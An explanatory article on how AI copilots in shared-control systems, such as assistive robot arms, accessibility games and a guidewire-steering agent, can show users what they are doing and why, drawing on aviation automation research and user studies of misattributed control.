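# How an AI copilot should communicate its intentions in shared control

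## What shared control is and what the human partner needs to know

In shared control, a person and a machine act on the same task at the same time. Assistive robot arms are a common example. Someone with limited use of their hands might push a joystick towards a cup on a table that also holds a bottle. Software uses the joystick input to estimate which object the person wants, and helps move the arm there. If the arm drifts towards the bottle, the person has to decide, while still operating the joystick, whether the software has picked the wrong object or is steering around something. Belsare, Karimi and colleagues (2026), in *What Is My Robot Thinking?*, studied arms of this kind and traced the difficulty to the fact that the arm's movement depends on an estimate of the person's goal that the person usually cannot see.

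Cimolino and Graham (2022), in *Two Heads Are Better Than One*, surveyed shared control in 55 systems from six fields: digital games, driving, creative tools, mobility aids such as wheelchairs, remotely operated robots, and surgery. They count control as shared when both partners control the same system directly, in real time, through a common interface. A lane-keeping assistant meets this definition because its motor can turn the wheel while the driver's hands are on it, but a phone that suggests a destination doesn't, because it has no control over the steering. *Meaningful human control* (2021) describes authority over the task as belonging to neither partner alone.

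The pilot is the person whose goals the task serves, and the copilot is the partner who assists. Players with disabilities already know these words from games consoles, where a second person can use a second controller to help the first. In *Game Accessibility Through Shared Control for People With Upper-Limb Impairments*, Mascetti, Manzoni and colleagues (2026) call this arrangement human cooperation, and they call it partial automation when software replaces the second person.

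### Splitting the actions and blending the commands

The simplest way to share control is to split the actions, so that one partner steers and the other jumps, for example. In the racing game *Mario Kart 8 Deluxe*, software can hold down the accelerator while the player does the rest. In the single-button game *Zac - O Esquilo*, an algorithm picks the direction of each move and the player picks the moment. For their paper *Automation Confusion*, Cimolino, Chen and colleagues (2023) built a fighting game that splits actions in the same way. The player presses the space bar to make a ninja attack with a sword, and if the player doesn't press it, software chooses between a bomb and a dart.

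When control is split cleanly, only one partner controls each action. Mascetti and colleagues note that human partners tend to agree on the division before they start, because overlapping control leaves both unsure who should step in. Even with a clean split, the pilot has to know which actions the software controls. Cimolino and colleagues call a mistaken idea of this "automation confusion".

An arm reaching for a cup offers no obvious line to draw, because both partners are moving the same gripper. Here designers usually blend the two commands into a weighted average:

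u = (1 − α)u_h + αu_r

The human's command is u_h, the robot's is u_r, and the arm executes u. The weight on the robot's command, α, runs from 0, where the person has full control, to 1, where the robot does. In the system that Belsare and colleagues describe, α changes from moment to moment. The software maintains a belief, which is a probability for each object the person might want. It takes the most probable object as the inferred goal, computes u_r to reach it, and raises α as its confidence grows. Engineers call this goal-inferring help shared autonomy. Designers decide how much weight to give the robot. *Shared Autonomy with IDA* (2024) describes a control-sharing setting, tuned by experiment, that trades assistance against the user's autonomy.

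Put the cup straight ahead and the bottle to the right, and write each command as a pair: rightward speed, then forward speed. The person pushes straight ahead, (0, 1). The software has inferred the bottle and commands (1, 0). With α = 0.6,

u = 0.4 × (0, 1) + 0.6 × (1, 0) = (0.6, 0.4).

The arm moves diagonally, more to the right than forward, and points at neither object. The person cannot tell from that motion alone what the robot has inferred. An α of 0.8 and a robot command of (0.75, 0.25), aimed at a third object between the two, would produce the same diagonal. Someone who knew α could in principle solve for u_r, but people don't do that while operating a joystick, and the answer would only be a direction. That direction would fit any object along the line, or a detour around an obstacle.

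Hidden assistance is sometimes acceptable. Cimolino and Graham describe Micron, a surgical instrument that filters out the tremor in a surgeon's hand and can leave the surgeon feeling in complete control. Micron doesn't infer what the surgeon is trying to do, so it has little to communicate. The pilot needs more information when the copilot has more discretion, and an arm that chooses between a cup and a bottle has a lot of discretion.

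Splitting and blending are only part of the design space, which Cimolino and Graham lay out along four dimensions:

- **Role** is who does what and when: the copilot may support the pilot in a task, take the task over on request, or own a task that the pilot never performs.
- **Supervision** is whether either partner steps in to correct the other's mistakes.
- **Influence** is whether one partner's actions depend on the other's, as when a driver feels the wheel pull and responds.
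- **Mediation** is how two commands become one: the system either combines them, as blending does, or selects one and drops the other.

Mediation determines how much the pilot can learn by pushing. Pushing harder always affects the motion under blending, but may have no effect under selection. For example, one lane-keeping assistant in the survey ignores steering that might take the car out of its lane. Mascetti and colleagues find that the scheme does not cover the arrangement human players commonly choose, in which each action belongs to exactly one partner.

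### How far the comparison with aviation goes

The word copilot comes from aviation. Sellen and Horvitz (2023), in *The Rise of the AI Co-Pilot*, defend the metaphor because it makes the machine subordinate to the pilot, who directs it, makes the critical decisions and carries final responsibility. This is a reasonable design aim, but it often doesn't describe existing systems. In all nine mobility aids that Cimolino and Graham surveyed, the software supervises the user, and one wheelchair gives the software more authority than its user.

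Two airline pilots do not normally steer together. One is the pilot-flying and the other takes the remaining tasks, so they divide the work rather than blend their control inputs. They can also talk to each other, as could the human pairs that Mascetti and colleagues observed, who negotiated strategy aloud as they played. A software copilot has no channel for this kind of discussion unless somebody designs one.

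The more useful lessons from aviation concern cockpit automation. The basic list of what a human partner needs to know comes from research on how airline crews worked with it.

### Three questions from the cockpit

*Human factors of advanced technology (glass cockpit) transport aircraft* (Wiener, 1989) reports a three-year study of crews at two US airlines who flew the Boeing 757, then a highly automated aircraft. The crews were generally enthusiastic but had mixed feelings about how automation affected their workload and errors. Wiener summarized their difficulties as three questions that pilots kept asking about the automation: "What is it doing?", "Why did it do that?" and "What will it do next?" Even among pilots with more than a year on the aircraft, about 55% agreed that the automation still surprised them.

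To find out what the surprises were, Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, asked pilots of another Boeing, the 737-300, to describe incidents with the flight management system, the computer that flies a programmed route. They received 135 replies. One crew's aircraft stayed level when it should have begun its descent. Air traffic control had earlier kept them below their planned cruising altitude, and they had never updated the altitude in the computer. By the time they worked this out, their speed had fallen from 280 knots to 190. Once they started the descent, the computer took the aircraft down at 6,000 feet a minute to get back to its planned path, which set off an alert at air traffic control.

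Sarter and Woods sorted such reports under Wiener's questions. Pilots who could not keep track of the system's current targets no longer knew what it was doing. Mode changes that nobody had commanded left them asking why. Pilots who have trouble following the system now will also have trouble predicting what it will do next. Incomplete knowledge of how the modes worked was part of the cause, and so was weak feedback. The data were usually somewhere in the cockpit, but pilots had to find and assemble them under time pressure.

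In a later report, *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents*, Woods and Sarter (1998) found that surprises are most likely when the automation acts without an immediately preceding instruction, the user's understanding of it has gaps, and it gives weak feedback about its activities. A goal-inferring arm nearly meets the first condition by design, since its share of the movement follows from an inference rather than an instruction. Crews also tended to discover the problem from the aircraft's behaviour rather than the displays, which left less time to recover. For the person at the table, too, the first sign of trouble is the drift.

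The aviation evidence has limits. Sarter and Woods sent their questionnaire to 887 pilots and asked specifically about surprises, so the replies show what kinds occur but give little indication of how often. Airline pilots are also trained professionals who spend much of a flight programming a system and then monitoring it. Their questions are a good guide to what people want to know, but how to answer someone who is steering at the same moment is a separate problem.

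A similar list came out of theory. Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014), in *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*, a US Army Research Laboratory report, proposed three levels of information that a machine should give its operator. They build on an older account of situation awareness, in which a person perceives the current state of things, comprehends it, and then projects it forward. *Agent Teaming Situation Awareness (ATSA)* (2023) glosses the levels as what the agent is trying to achieve, why it is doing so, and what the human should expect to happen. They sit easily beside the pilots' questions:

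| Pilot's question | Transparency level | A possible answer from the robot arm |
|---|---|---|
| What is it doing? | 1: goals and current actions | Reaching for the bottle |
| Why is it doing that? | 2: reasoning and constraints | The last joystick movements fitted the bottle better than the cup |
| What will it do next? | 3: projected outcomes and their uncertainty | Grasp the bottle in about three seconds, unless the pilot steers away |

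The match is imperfect because later authors disagree about where goals belong. *Tools and methods for Human-Autonomy Teaming* (2022) places the agent's goals and intentions at level 1. *Designing Intent Communication for Agent-Human Collaboration* (2025) keeps level 1 for operational status and moves goals to level 2. For a robot arm, the first placement is more useful. The pilot can already see the arm moving right, but not the goal the copilot has inferred, so that goal belongs under "What is it doing?" The evidence for the inference then answers "Why?" *A transparency-based action model implemented in a robotic physical trainer* (2024) summarises another such scale, which labels two of its levels "Why" and "What next".

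Belsare and colleagues object that such frameworks clarify what transparency means but offer little empirical guidance on what to display while someone is steering. The original model also mainly covered what the operator learns about the machine. With a joystick, information also flows from the pilot to the copilot, because every push is evidence about the pilot's goal. The arm may be heading for the bottle because the first push was ambiguous. The three questions have a practical advantage over the levels because an evaluator can ask a pilot these questions in plain words and check the answers against what the copilot was doing.

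### Legible, predictable, transparent, trusted

A well-behaved copilot may be called legible, predictable or transparent. These terms sound alike, but a copilot can have one of these qualities without the others. Motion is legible when an observer can quickly tell its goal from the movement. A copilot is predictable to the extent that the pilot can say in advance what it will do. Transparency, as Chen and colleagues define it, is how well the interface helps an operator understand the machine's intent, performance, plans and reasoning.

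When an arm takes the shortest path to a bottle right behind the cup, its motion is predictable to anyone who knows the goal but hardly legible, because other people would struggle to tell which object it is reaching for. A screen that accurately shows the inferred goal switching back and forth between cup and bottle is transparent, but the arm is still unpredictable. Belsare and colleagues add the term goal legibility for how clearly the user can identify the inferred goal from what the interface presents. A label on a screen can provide this even when the arm's motion is ambiguous.

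Trust is the pilot's attitude that the copilot will help to reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain. *Explainable Goal-Driven Agents and Robots* (2020) describes trust as the agent's willingness to help, which is a mistake because the pilot is the one who trusts. Reliance is a behaviour, measured by how much of the work the pilot leaves to the copilot. Pilots often rely more on a copilot they trust more, but not always. For example, a player who cannot press the accelerator relies on software to press it, whether or not they trust the software.

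People can rely on automation too much or too little. Cimolino and colleagues distinguish misuse, where people give automation tasks it cannot do, from disuse, where they withhold tasks it can do. Sellen and Horvitz recall that early users of the autopilot sometimes accepted its output blindly, or failed to act until it prompted them. The designer's goal is therefore calibrated trust, high where the copilot is right and low where it is wrong, rather than more trust. A good display will sometimes lower trust. For example, when the screen shows "bottle", a person who wants the cup ought to trust the arm less and steer away.

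### Why there is so little time to explain

In shared control, the pilot has to interpret the machine while continuously supplying commands to it. Belsare and colleagues make this their main contrast with explanations given outside the control loop. A doctor reading a diagnosis suggested by an AI system, for example, can stop to reread it, look at the scan again, or ask a colleague. In the five seconds or so that a pilot spends listening to a dozen-word sentence, an arm moving at ten centimetres a second covers half a metre, which may be the whole distance to the bottle.

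As a situation becomes faster, stranger or more critical, people need more information and communication but have less attention to spare for either. Woods and Sarter call this the escalation principle. An interface that requires people to read at such a moment adds to the workload it was meant to reduce.

Choosing when to give information can partly solve this problem. *Designing Intent Communication for Agent-Human Collaboration* recommends fuller information about reasoning and plans during planning phases and when uncertainty is high. It also argues that people can infer an agent's intent from minimal cues in highly familiar tasks. A copilot could show its inferred goal throughout the reach and wait until the arm is still to explain its reasons.

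## How users come to misread who did what and why

Before choosing displays or sounds for a copilot, a designer has to find out what its users get wrong. Asking them is not enough, because people who misunderstand a system are often content with it. Games are a good place to study these misunderstandings because researchers can log every button press and compare it with what the software did.

The problem surfaced in a study of a different topic. *Beyond Fun* (Cimolino, Askari and Graham, 2021) describes hospital sessions in which six people with spinal cord injuries played games while using a motorised cycling machine. In *Dino Dash*, the player steers a dinosaur that collects eggs, and in *Dozo Quest*, a spiky ball that rolls through a dungeon. In both games, pedalling sets the speed, and a gamepad sets the direction and triggers attacks. Four of the six could not pedal, so the machine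 moved their legs and software controlled the speed. Players who could not manage a gamepad could use a joystick or a switch held in the mouth, and software took over any controls they still could not operate.

With this help, all six players could play both games, and they liked having it fitted to their abilities. But EQUIS Lab's summary of its research, *Improving Accessibility through Partial Automation*, adds that the AI's behaviour confused some of them. These players became frustrated when their character automatically did something they disliked, and tried to take control of the automation.

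### Ten beginners and one button

To study the confusion, Cimolino and colleagues recruited ten adults who had played video games for less than 100 hours in their lives. Six were parents who wanted to play with their children, and the other four wanted to keep up with friends or siblings. Everyone played two games, for about 15 minutes each, using only the space bar.

In the fighting game *Ninja Showdown*, the player controls only the sword of a ninja called Emi, and the software chooses between bombs and darts. Swords beat bombs, bombs beat darts, and darts beat swords. The opponent shows his weapon just before the attack, so the player has a moment to decide whether to use the sword or let the software choose.

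The second game was a version of *Spelunky*, in which an explorer runs through caves full of snakes and bats. Software controls all movement, including jumps, and selects a whip, rope or bomb to suit the situation. The player decides only when to use the selected item.

Both games had cues to show what the software was up to:

| Game | Cue | What the player sees or hears | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
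| *Ninja Showdown* | Intention | Thought bubble beside Emi | The attack the software will make unless the player presses |
| *Ninja Showdown* | Action | Speech bubble above Emi | The attack the software has chosen |
| *Spelunky* | Option | Thought bubble holding an item | What the space bar will do now |
| *Spelunky* | Refusal | A voice: "Nah" or "Huh" | The press did nothing |

The researchers drilled the players on the scoring rules with cards, read them an explanation of what the space bar did, and gave them a tutorial for each game. During play, they recorded the screen, the player's gaze and every key press. They also asked players to think aloud and to explain why they had done certain things. In a half-hour interview afterwards, they asked which actions each player believed they could control. They built their theory from these records, session by session, instead of testing a hypothesis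 fixed in advance.

Nine of the ten players were confused at least once about how to control at least one of the games.

### Five kinds of mistaken belief

Players press keys and interpret what follows to build a mental model of how the game responds. This becomes unreliable when software acts at the same time, because some of what follows a key press is unrelated to it.

Over-attribution is the belief that one controls an action that the automation controls. One player guessed that the B key would make Emi use the bomb. When she pressed it, Emi happened to pull out a bomb, and the player took this as confirmation. Another player concluded that the left arrow produced bombs and the right arrow darts, though neither key did anything. Such theories are hard to disprove by testing. If the software picks the bomb half the time, a player who presses B will see her theory confirmed in half of her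 tests, and has a one in eight chance of seeing it confirmed three times in a row.

When airline pilots ask "What is it doing?", one of their three questions, they assume that the automation is acting. But five of the ten players believed at some point that they could make the *Spelunky* explorer jump, and a player who thinks she made it jump has no reason to ask why the software did.

Under-attribution is the opposite belief, where users think they have no control over an action they do control. One player thought the space bar produced bombs, but she kept getting swords. It seemed to her that Emi was ignoring her, and she decided that she could not control either character. She was producing every sword herself, but because she was wrong about what the key did, she took the swords as evidence that she had no control.

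The other three errors concern the rules of the game. The most instructive is the extra rule, which is a belief in a rule the game doesn't have. Five players believed for part of their time that Emi's thought bubble predicted the opponent's weapon. One of them saw a bomb in the bubble and pressed for the sword, which beats a bomb. But the opponent was already visibly holding a dart, which beat her sword. If she hadn't pressed anything, Emi would have thrown the bomb and won the point. A likely reason for the misreading is that players most want to know the opponent's next move, so they take a picture of a weapon in a bubble to be the answer.

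An overly simple rule covers only some of what happens. One man knew that the space bar made the explorer attack, use a rope or throw a bomb, but not which of these it would do at a given moment. He pressed it so often that he seldom had time to see the Option cue. When the researchers asked, he said he knew what his explorer would do.

A player who doesn't know a rule has no explanation for what happens. One woman knew only that the space bar attacked. She pressed it to kill a snake while the software had the bomb selected, and when the bomb appeared, she protested that she was not in control. Cimolino and colleagues compare this to mode confusion in aircraft, where the same input has different effects depending on a state the pilot has not noticed.

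### Why tutorials and cues did not prevent it

Cimolino and colleagues think the two games gave players all the information they needed. Players mostly went wrong by misreading feedback, as with Emi's thought bubble, or by missing it. One player pressed the control key hoping for a sword, saw a sword in her opponent's hand a round later, and concluded that she was commanding the opponent. The woman who was surprised by the bomb in *Spelunky* had already thrown one during the tutorial, but still said that the space bar was for attacking.

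But the games did not provide all the feedback players could have had. *Ninja Showdown* had no equivalent of the "Nah" in *Spelunky*. During its tutorial, a player pressed the space bar while Emi was already using a bomb. The game did not indicate that the press had no effect, and the player seems to have concluded that the space bar made bombs.

Players' expectations also led them to misread the controls. Two players started tapping the space bar in time with the explorer's jumps almost at once, perhaps because they had played similar games as children. Others invented a link between a key and an action, such as J for jump. Drivers make a similar mistake. In a 1998 survey that Cimolino and colleagues cite, 18% of drivers with anti-lock brakes thought they had to pump the pedal to activate them, although the system pumps the brakes itself.

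Wishful thinking was perhaps the largest source of misreadings. One player could not trust Emi to choose the right weapon, reasoned that somebody must be able to, and noted that she herself was the only other person there. Cimolino's (2023) doctoral thesis, *Improving the Accessibility of Digital Games Using Partial Automation*, likewise connects misattribution with moments when players cannot make the game do what they want. A clearer icon will therefore not prevent every misreading, because a person who badly wants control will find evidence that they have it.

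To address these causes, the study recommends that designers test whether their target users understand the cues, and reinforce an icon in another way, such as by having Emi say aloud which weapon she is considering. It also recommends training people before play, quizzing them on what is happening, and telling them what to do when they dislike the automation's choice. Cimolino and colleagues also suggest letting the player control every action, with software stepping in only when the player fails to act. That would remove much of the frustration, but it might make attribution harder, since either partner could have caused any action.

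These findings call for caution because only ten people took part and they did not play versions without automation for comparison, so some of the confusion may have come from the games themselves. The prompts may also have encouraged a few theories, since people who are asked why they pressed a key will usually find a reason. But the confusion is not limited to novices, since it also appeared in the rehabilitation study, where every participant had at least 50 hours of gaming experience. Mascetti and colleagues, who studied 13 players with upper-limb impairments, note that evidence from players with disabilities is still limited.

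### What confusion looks like from outside

A confused player behaves in ways that an observer can learn to recognise:

| What the observer sees | What the player may believe | Example from the study |
|---|---|---|
| Trying keys that have no function | There must be a key for the action I want | Pressing the arrow keys to get something other than swords |
| Repeating a key after a lucky result | I have found the right key | Pressing the control key again to test a theory |
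| Stopping to watch | I am not sure which actions are mine | Waiting to see whether the explorer jumps without help |
| Pressing along with an automated action | I am causing this, or helping | Tapping the space bar at each jump |
| Mashing, or pressing constantly with no particular aim | Pressing is good, whatever it does | Pressing out of habit, for fear of dying otherwise |
| Changing how one presses | The result depends on the way I press | Pressing the left side of the space bar to go left |

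The player who pressed different sides of the space bar knew that it was a single key. Pressing one side or the other still seemed to work some of the time, because the explorer was going to turn left or right anyway.

Stopping to watch shows that the player is unsure, but it is also the best way to find out what the software is doing, because anything the character does while the player's hands are still must come from the software. Players who kept pressing lost that evidence. Those who alternated between pressing and watching had the most accurate mental models.

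A user's mood is a poor guide to whether they understand who is doing what. Two players enjoyed *Spelunky* partly because they wrongly thought they were making the explorer jump. Frustration sometimes helped. One woman wanted a key for rejecting Emi's choice, gave up looking for it, and then realised that pressing the key for the sword already rejected it. Another became so frustrated that she stopped paying attention. She decided that pressing the space bar constantly would win every round of *Ninja Showdown*, and often didn't notice when she had lost.

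A complaint about the automation is not always a reason to remove it. All but one of the players said they would have preferred to play without it. When the researchers let one of them try *Spelunky* with full manual control, she could not get across the first platforms.

No one has catalogued these behaviours for a robot arm in the same way. With a joystick, the equivalents would probably be letting go to see what the arm does, following its movement with the stick, holding the stick at full deflection throughout, and making short jabs instead of pushing steadily.

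### Reading a recorded session

The study's methods can be turned into a procedure for going through logs and video:

1. **Write down who controls what.** List every action, the partner who controls it, and the conditions under which that changes. Without this list an observer can share the user's mistake.
2. **Put everything on one timeline.** This includes the user's inputs, the copilot's actions, the cues, the video and what the user said. Gaze data is valuable if it is available.
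3. **Mark the misleading moments.** These are inputs that had no effect, and copilot actions that came so soon after an input that they looked like its result. False beliefs tend to start here.
4. **Mark the behaviours in the table above.** Treat each as a reason to look closer, because the same behaviour can have several causes. Constant pressing may come from a mistaken rule, from boredom or from a physical difficulty with the button.
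5. **Check what the user looked at.** If a cue was on screen and the user never looked at it, they missed it. If they looked and then acted against it, they may have misread it. If there was nothing to look at, the feedback was missing.
6. **Compare the user's account with the list from step 1.** Ask "Who made it do that?" about actions on both sides of the division. Questions about the copilot's actions alone will reveal over-attribution but miss users who don't recognise their own.
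7. **Write each episode as a short story.** It should give the belief, the behaviour that followed and the event that seemed to confirm it. Cimolino and colleagues wrote such stories to check that their categories made sense of the data.

The designer should then compare episodes across users. If five out of ten misread the same bubble, the designer should change it, but if only one presses J to jump, a sentence in the training may be enough.

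The final score doesn't show whether a player understood who did what and why. A player can win a round of *Ninja Showdown* with a false theory, and in *Spelunky* the software does most of the playing.

### When the users are experts

Clinicians who already know the task and exactly which part of it the software has taken over should avoid most of these errors, but they can still have trouble working with a copilot. Fischer, Robertshaw and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician-AI Collaboration in Endovascular Neurointerventions*, tested an AI agent that helps steer a guidewire, the thin wire that a doctor threads through the arteries to reach a blood clot in the brain. The doctor works from outside the body and can only rotate the wire, which turns its tip, and translate it, which moves it forward or back.

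Thirteen people took part: ten specialists in this kind of procedure, one other radiologist and two medical students. They watched live X-ray as they guided a wire through a 3D-printed model of a patient's arteries, and had four minutes to reach one of two branches of the carotid artery in the neck. The agent had learned entirely in simulation, where it reached the target in 81% of attempts. On its own in the physical model, it reached the target in 23%, so the participants were working with a copilot that was often wrong.

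| Arrangement | Success | Median usability score (0–100) | Clinicians ranking it last |
|---|---|---|---|
| By hand, no robot | 100% | Not rated | 0 of 11 |
| Person controls the robot | 95% | 75.0 | 0 of 11 |
| AI displays advice, person controls | 92–97% | 57.5 | 4 of 11 |
| AI rotates, person translates | 92–97% | 72.5 | 0 of 11 |
| Person rotates, AI translates | 38% | 50.0 | 6 of 11 |
| AI does both for part of the route | 92–97% | 77.5 | 1 of 11 |
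| AI alone | 23% | Not rated | Not ranked |

Handing over translation had very different results from handing over rotation, because translation is the movement that commits the wire to a branch. The agent was the same in both cases, and control was cleanly divided, with the agent taking one of the two movements.

When the agent controlled translation, it could push the wire forward before the clinician had finished turning the tip, and clinicians could not anticipate when this would happen. The failures occurred when the agent trapped the wire in the wrong vessel. When the agent controlled rotation, the clinician could wait at a fork until the tip pointed the right way before advancing, so a rotation error by the agent did not have to cause a failure. Several clinicians also thought the agent was better at rotating than they were.

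Keeping control of translation thus let the clinicians veto the AI and watch what it did, much like the players who took their hands off the keyboard. The waiting may have added some time. Successful attempts took a median of 85 seconds with AI rotation and 64 seconds when the person controlled the robot alone, although the difference was not statistically significant.

An arrangement that fails in most attempts will get poor ratings whatever the reason, so the scores don't show whether clinicians disliked working with an unpredictable partner or simply disliked failing. The sample was also small, and although the workload ratings favoured AI rotation too, the difference was not reliable. The clinicians' comments are better evidence here. Even those who liked AI rotation remained unsure of the agent's intentions. The agent had learned to navigate alone and took no account of what the clinician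 was trying to do.

The advice arrangement shows that more information about the agent would not necessarily have helped. Dials beside the X-ray image displayed the rotation and translation that the agent recommended from moment to moment. Clinicians found them unclear and too quick to change. Fischer and colleagues suggest that this is because the agent makes many small back-and-forth movements to position the wire before it advances, so displaying each movement obscures the overall plan. The dials gave so much detail on the pilots' question "What is it doing?" that clinicians found it harder to answer "What will it do next?"

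Eight of the eleven clinicians preferred working by hand. Of the arrangements that used the AI, the one ranked best overall was a button that gave the agent control of both movements while the clinician held it down. When the clinicians could choose where to use the button, 97% of attempts succeeded. They often switched the agent on at the start or after failing to get past a difficult fork themselves, and the times they switched it off were consistent with their having seen it enter the wrong vessel. An expert can recognise that mistake on the X-ray image, but a beginner might well miss it and would need the copilot to make clear which branch it intends to take.

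### When help feels like being ignored

A pilot can also understand the division of work and succeed more often, yet still feel that the copilot isn't responding to their input. *To the Noise and Back* (Yoneda, Sun and colleagues, 2023) reports a case of this with an early copilot based on a diffusion model, the kind of neural network best known for generating images. Here, the network learned to turn random noise into plausible movements like those in successful demonstrations of a task.

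The copilot first adds noise to the pilot's command:

ã = √ᾱ · a_h + √(1 − ᾱ) · ε

Here a_h is the pilot's command, ε is random noise, and ᾱ sets how much of the command is kept. The network then removes the noise step by step, which moves the command towards the actions demonstrated in that situation. If ᾱ is close to 1, the pilot's command comes through almost unchanged. If it is close to 0, almost none of the command remains, and the robot does something sensible that may be unrelated to what the pilot wanted. The copilot keeps no list of possible goals, so it has no inferred goal to show the pilot.

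In a test on a real robot, 14 people used two joysticks to place a ring on one of two posts while watching the arm on video. They tried it with and without the copilot, and the researchers did not tell them which was which. With the copilot, success rose from 89% to 100% and the average attempt fell from 209 steps to 144. People rated the copilot higher on being helpful, consistent, collaborative and trustworthy, but not on being responsive. Yoneda and colleagues think this is because the copilot strongly corrected commands that led away from both posts, which made people feel that it did not respect their input.

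In two simulated spacecraft tasks, the same kind of copilot scored higher on all five qualities, including responsiveness. Those tasks were far harder, and the 17 participants landed the craft in under 2% of attempts without help and 32% with it. Someone who crashes almost every time may feel that a correction finally makes the craft respond to their controls, while someone who succeeds nine times in ten may notice being overruled. This is only a plausible reading, since the tasks differed in other ways, but it suggests that silent corrections need more explanation when the pilot is more skilled.

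For an arm that blends commands, an observer can find these moments in the log. Rearranging the blending formula gives the gap between what the pilot commanded and what the arm did:

u − u_h = α(u_r − u_h)

The gap is large when the robot's weight is high and the two partners disagree. In the earlier example of the cup and the bottle, the pilot's command has a length of 1 and the gap has a length of about 0.85, so the copilot's change is nearly as large as the command itself. Video of these moments will show whether the pilot pushed harder, let go or gave up. Responsiveness also merits a separate question, because asking only about helpfulness would have missed the problem in the ring task.

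## What users ask the copilot to tell them

Logs and video can show where a pilot went wrong, but to learn what the pilot would have liked to know at the time, researchers have to ask soon after the pilot has shared control with a machine. Pilots who have also shared control with another person can more easily say what information the machine didn't provide. In the study by Mascetti and colleagues, each of the 13 players with upper-limb impairments mentioned earlier played one match with a human copilot, who could talk, and one with a software copilot, which could not.

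### One match with a person and one with software

The game was *Rocket League*, in which cars knock a ball into a goal. The ball is about three times as tall as a car. A player can steer, accelerate, brake, jump, pull the handbrake for a tight turn, or boost, which uses fuel for a burst of speed. Driving over a charging pad restores the fuel. The player and the copilot shared one car and played against a single computer opponent for five minutes.

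Before the first match, the players chose which of the six actions to keep. Ten assigned each action either to themselves or to the copilot, and the other three shared some actions with it. Two players kept only the steering, and two others gave it to the copilot. Each player kept the same division for both matches, and the order of the matches varied between players.

The human copilot was one of the researchers, who had moderate experience of the game and tried to support each player's plans without imposing his own. The software copilot was Nexto, a freely available bot that had learned to play the whole game at a superhuman level. The researchers did not retrain it to cooperate. At each step it computed a full set of commands for the car, and the team's framework, GamePals, discarded those for the actions the player controlled. Nexto therefore chose its jumps as though it would also be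 steering. It received the car's position and speed, but not the player's button presses.

The players thought aloud as they played. The researchers combined the screen, the sound and both partners' button presses into one video, and interviewed each player for about ten minutes at the end. They asked, among other things, whether the AI's actions had always been clear and predictable.

All 13 managed to play, and seven said they could not have done so without a copilot. On average they lost by 0.4 goals with the human copilot and won by 0.1 with the software. That difference was not significant, nor were the differences in ratings of workload and experience. The study could easily have missed a real difference, since the researchers had calculated that they needed 17 people to detect even a large one. Still, the software did not do noticeably worse than the human, so poor results alone are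 unlikely to explain the complaints about it.

### Why players could not follow the software

The simplest reason was that four players lost track of which actions they had handed over to the copilot. One of them, participant P9, could not understand why his car kept jumping, because he had forgotten that the copilot controlled the jumps.

Two others credited or blamed the wrong partner. P5, who shared control of the jump with the software, thought he had made a good jump that the copilot had made. GamePals makes the car jump if either partner triggers it, so players can't tell from the car's movement who did. P12 boosted at the right moment to reach the ball, but the copilot failed to hit it, and she blamed herself. Cimolino and colleagues had found similar misattributions in beginners. Some of the confusion in *Rocket League* also arose with the human copilot, so Mascetti and colleagues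 propose the broader name "collaboration confusion".

Other players knew that the copilot had acted, but not why. Nexto often used tactics that beginners don't know, such as jumping to turn the car round, which is easier in the air than on the ground. The copilot did this when P10 was reversing towards a ball behind the car. P10 controlled the steering, so he had to make the turn himself, but he didn't understand what the jump was for and landed facing the wrong way.

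The software also received the complete state of the game, including information the players lacked. It sometimes jumped to hit a ball outside the camera's view, and three players experienced these jumps, which had no visible cause.

Mascetti and colleagues report that the copilot made 15 decisions a second, or one every 67 milliseconds. Their technical description, however, gives one decision every 15 frames in a game running at 120 frames a second, which is eight a second. At either rate, the copilot could change course before a person had reacted to its last move.

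The detours for fuel are perhaps the most useful example for a designer. P12 controlled the boost and the jump, and the copilot steered. When her boosting towards the ball ran down the fuel, the copilot turned away towards a charging pad. The single word "fuel" would have explained the detour, but P12 saw only a car driving away from the ball for no apparent reason, and she couldn't turn it back.

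Players sometimes understood the copilot's help without an explanation. P4 liked how it braked slightly to control his speed, even while he was accelerating. In P11's match, the copilot braked before the car overshot the ball, leaving the car in the right place to score. Both players could see what the braking was for. Players were confused by actions whose purpose wasn't visible on screen because it depended on the fuel gauge or on a tactic they had never learned.

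### Who preferred which copilot

Seven players preferred the human copilot, five preferred the software, and P9 did not name a favourite. Eight players, including two who preferred the software, said that being able to communicate made playing with a person feel more natural. P8, who preferred the human, could not work out the logic of the software's jumps and found it hard to coordinate with them. P3 thought the human was better at correcting her steering.

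Three of the five who chose the software valued not having to depend on another person. Two of the five, P1 and P2, thought it played better than the human and was more predictable. P2 said he knew what he and the software each had to do. P1's button presses suggest he was willing to rely on it. He shared the jump control with both copilots, but he jumped 22 times to the human's 13 and only 4 times to the software's 72.

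The same bot was therefore predictable to some players and baffling to others. Experience is a likely reason, since players who knew similar games generally adapted quickly. Three of the five who preferred the software had played *Rocket League* before, compared with two of the seven who preferred the human. These numbers are far too small to be conclusive, but they suggest a copilot should let its pilot choose how much it explains.

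The seven participants who voted for the human copilot may also have had reasons other than his ability to talk. He was a weaker player, his style was closer to the participants' own, and he adjusted to each of them. Any of these differences could have made him easier to follow. He was also supervising the study, so some people may have been reluctant to tell him that they preferred the bot.

### What players talked about with the human copilot

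Mascetti and colleagues identified six topics of conversation in the recordings. When the copilot was software, players could not talk to it, so they often asked the supervisor questions instead. Those questions and the interviews show which of the six topics players missed discussing.

| Topic | With the human copilot | What players wanted in the software match |
|---|---|---|
| Instructing | As a match heads for a tie, the copilot explains overtime | P3, P9 and P11 ask which goal to score in; P6 asks how to move in the air |
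| Signalling | The copilot warns that the ball is close to their own goal | P3 asks for help finding the ball; P6, P8 and P12 want cues that clarify the copilot's actions |
| Planning | P5 proposes boosting as soon as play starts, and the copilot agrees | P10 asks what the copilot's strategy is; P12 wants to discuss it |
| Commanding | P7 calls out "Jump!" | P3, P4 and P5 want to give orders by voice; P11 wants reminders to boost |
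| Motivating | The copilot praises a good save | No request |
| Small talk | P1 asks whether the copilot is any good at the game | No request |

Mascetti and colleagues suggest that players may not expect companionship from software. Still, four players said small talk built a sense of complicity with the copilot and improved their collaboration. It may also have distracted two players, whose actions became less precise while they chatted.

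Much of the signalling was about the game rather than the copilot, such as the time remaining or the position of a goal. When the human copilot did explain his own actions, he could do so afterwards. He once pulled the handbrake to help P11 turn more tightly, then told him what he had done and why. The turn was over by the end of the explanation, which took about a dozen words, but the explanation could still help P11 recognise the next one. Commands during play were often a single word.

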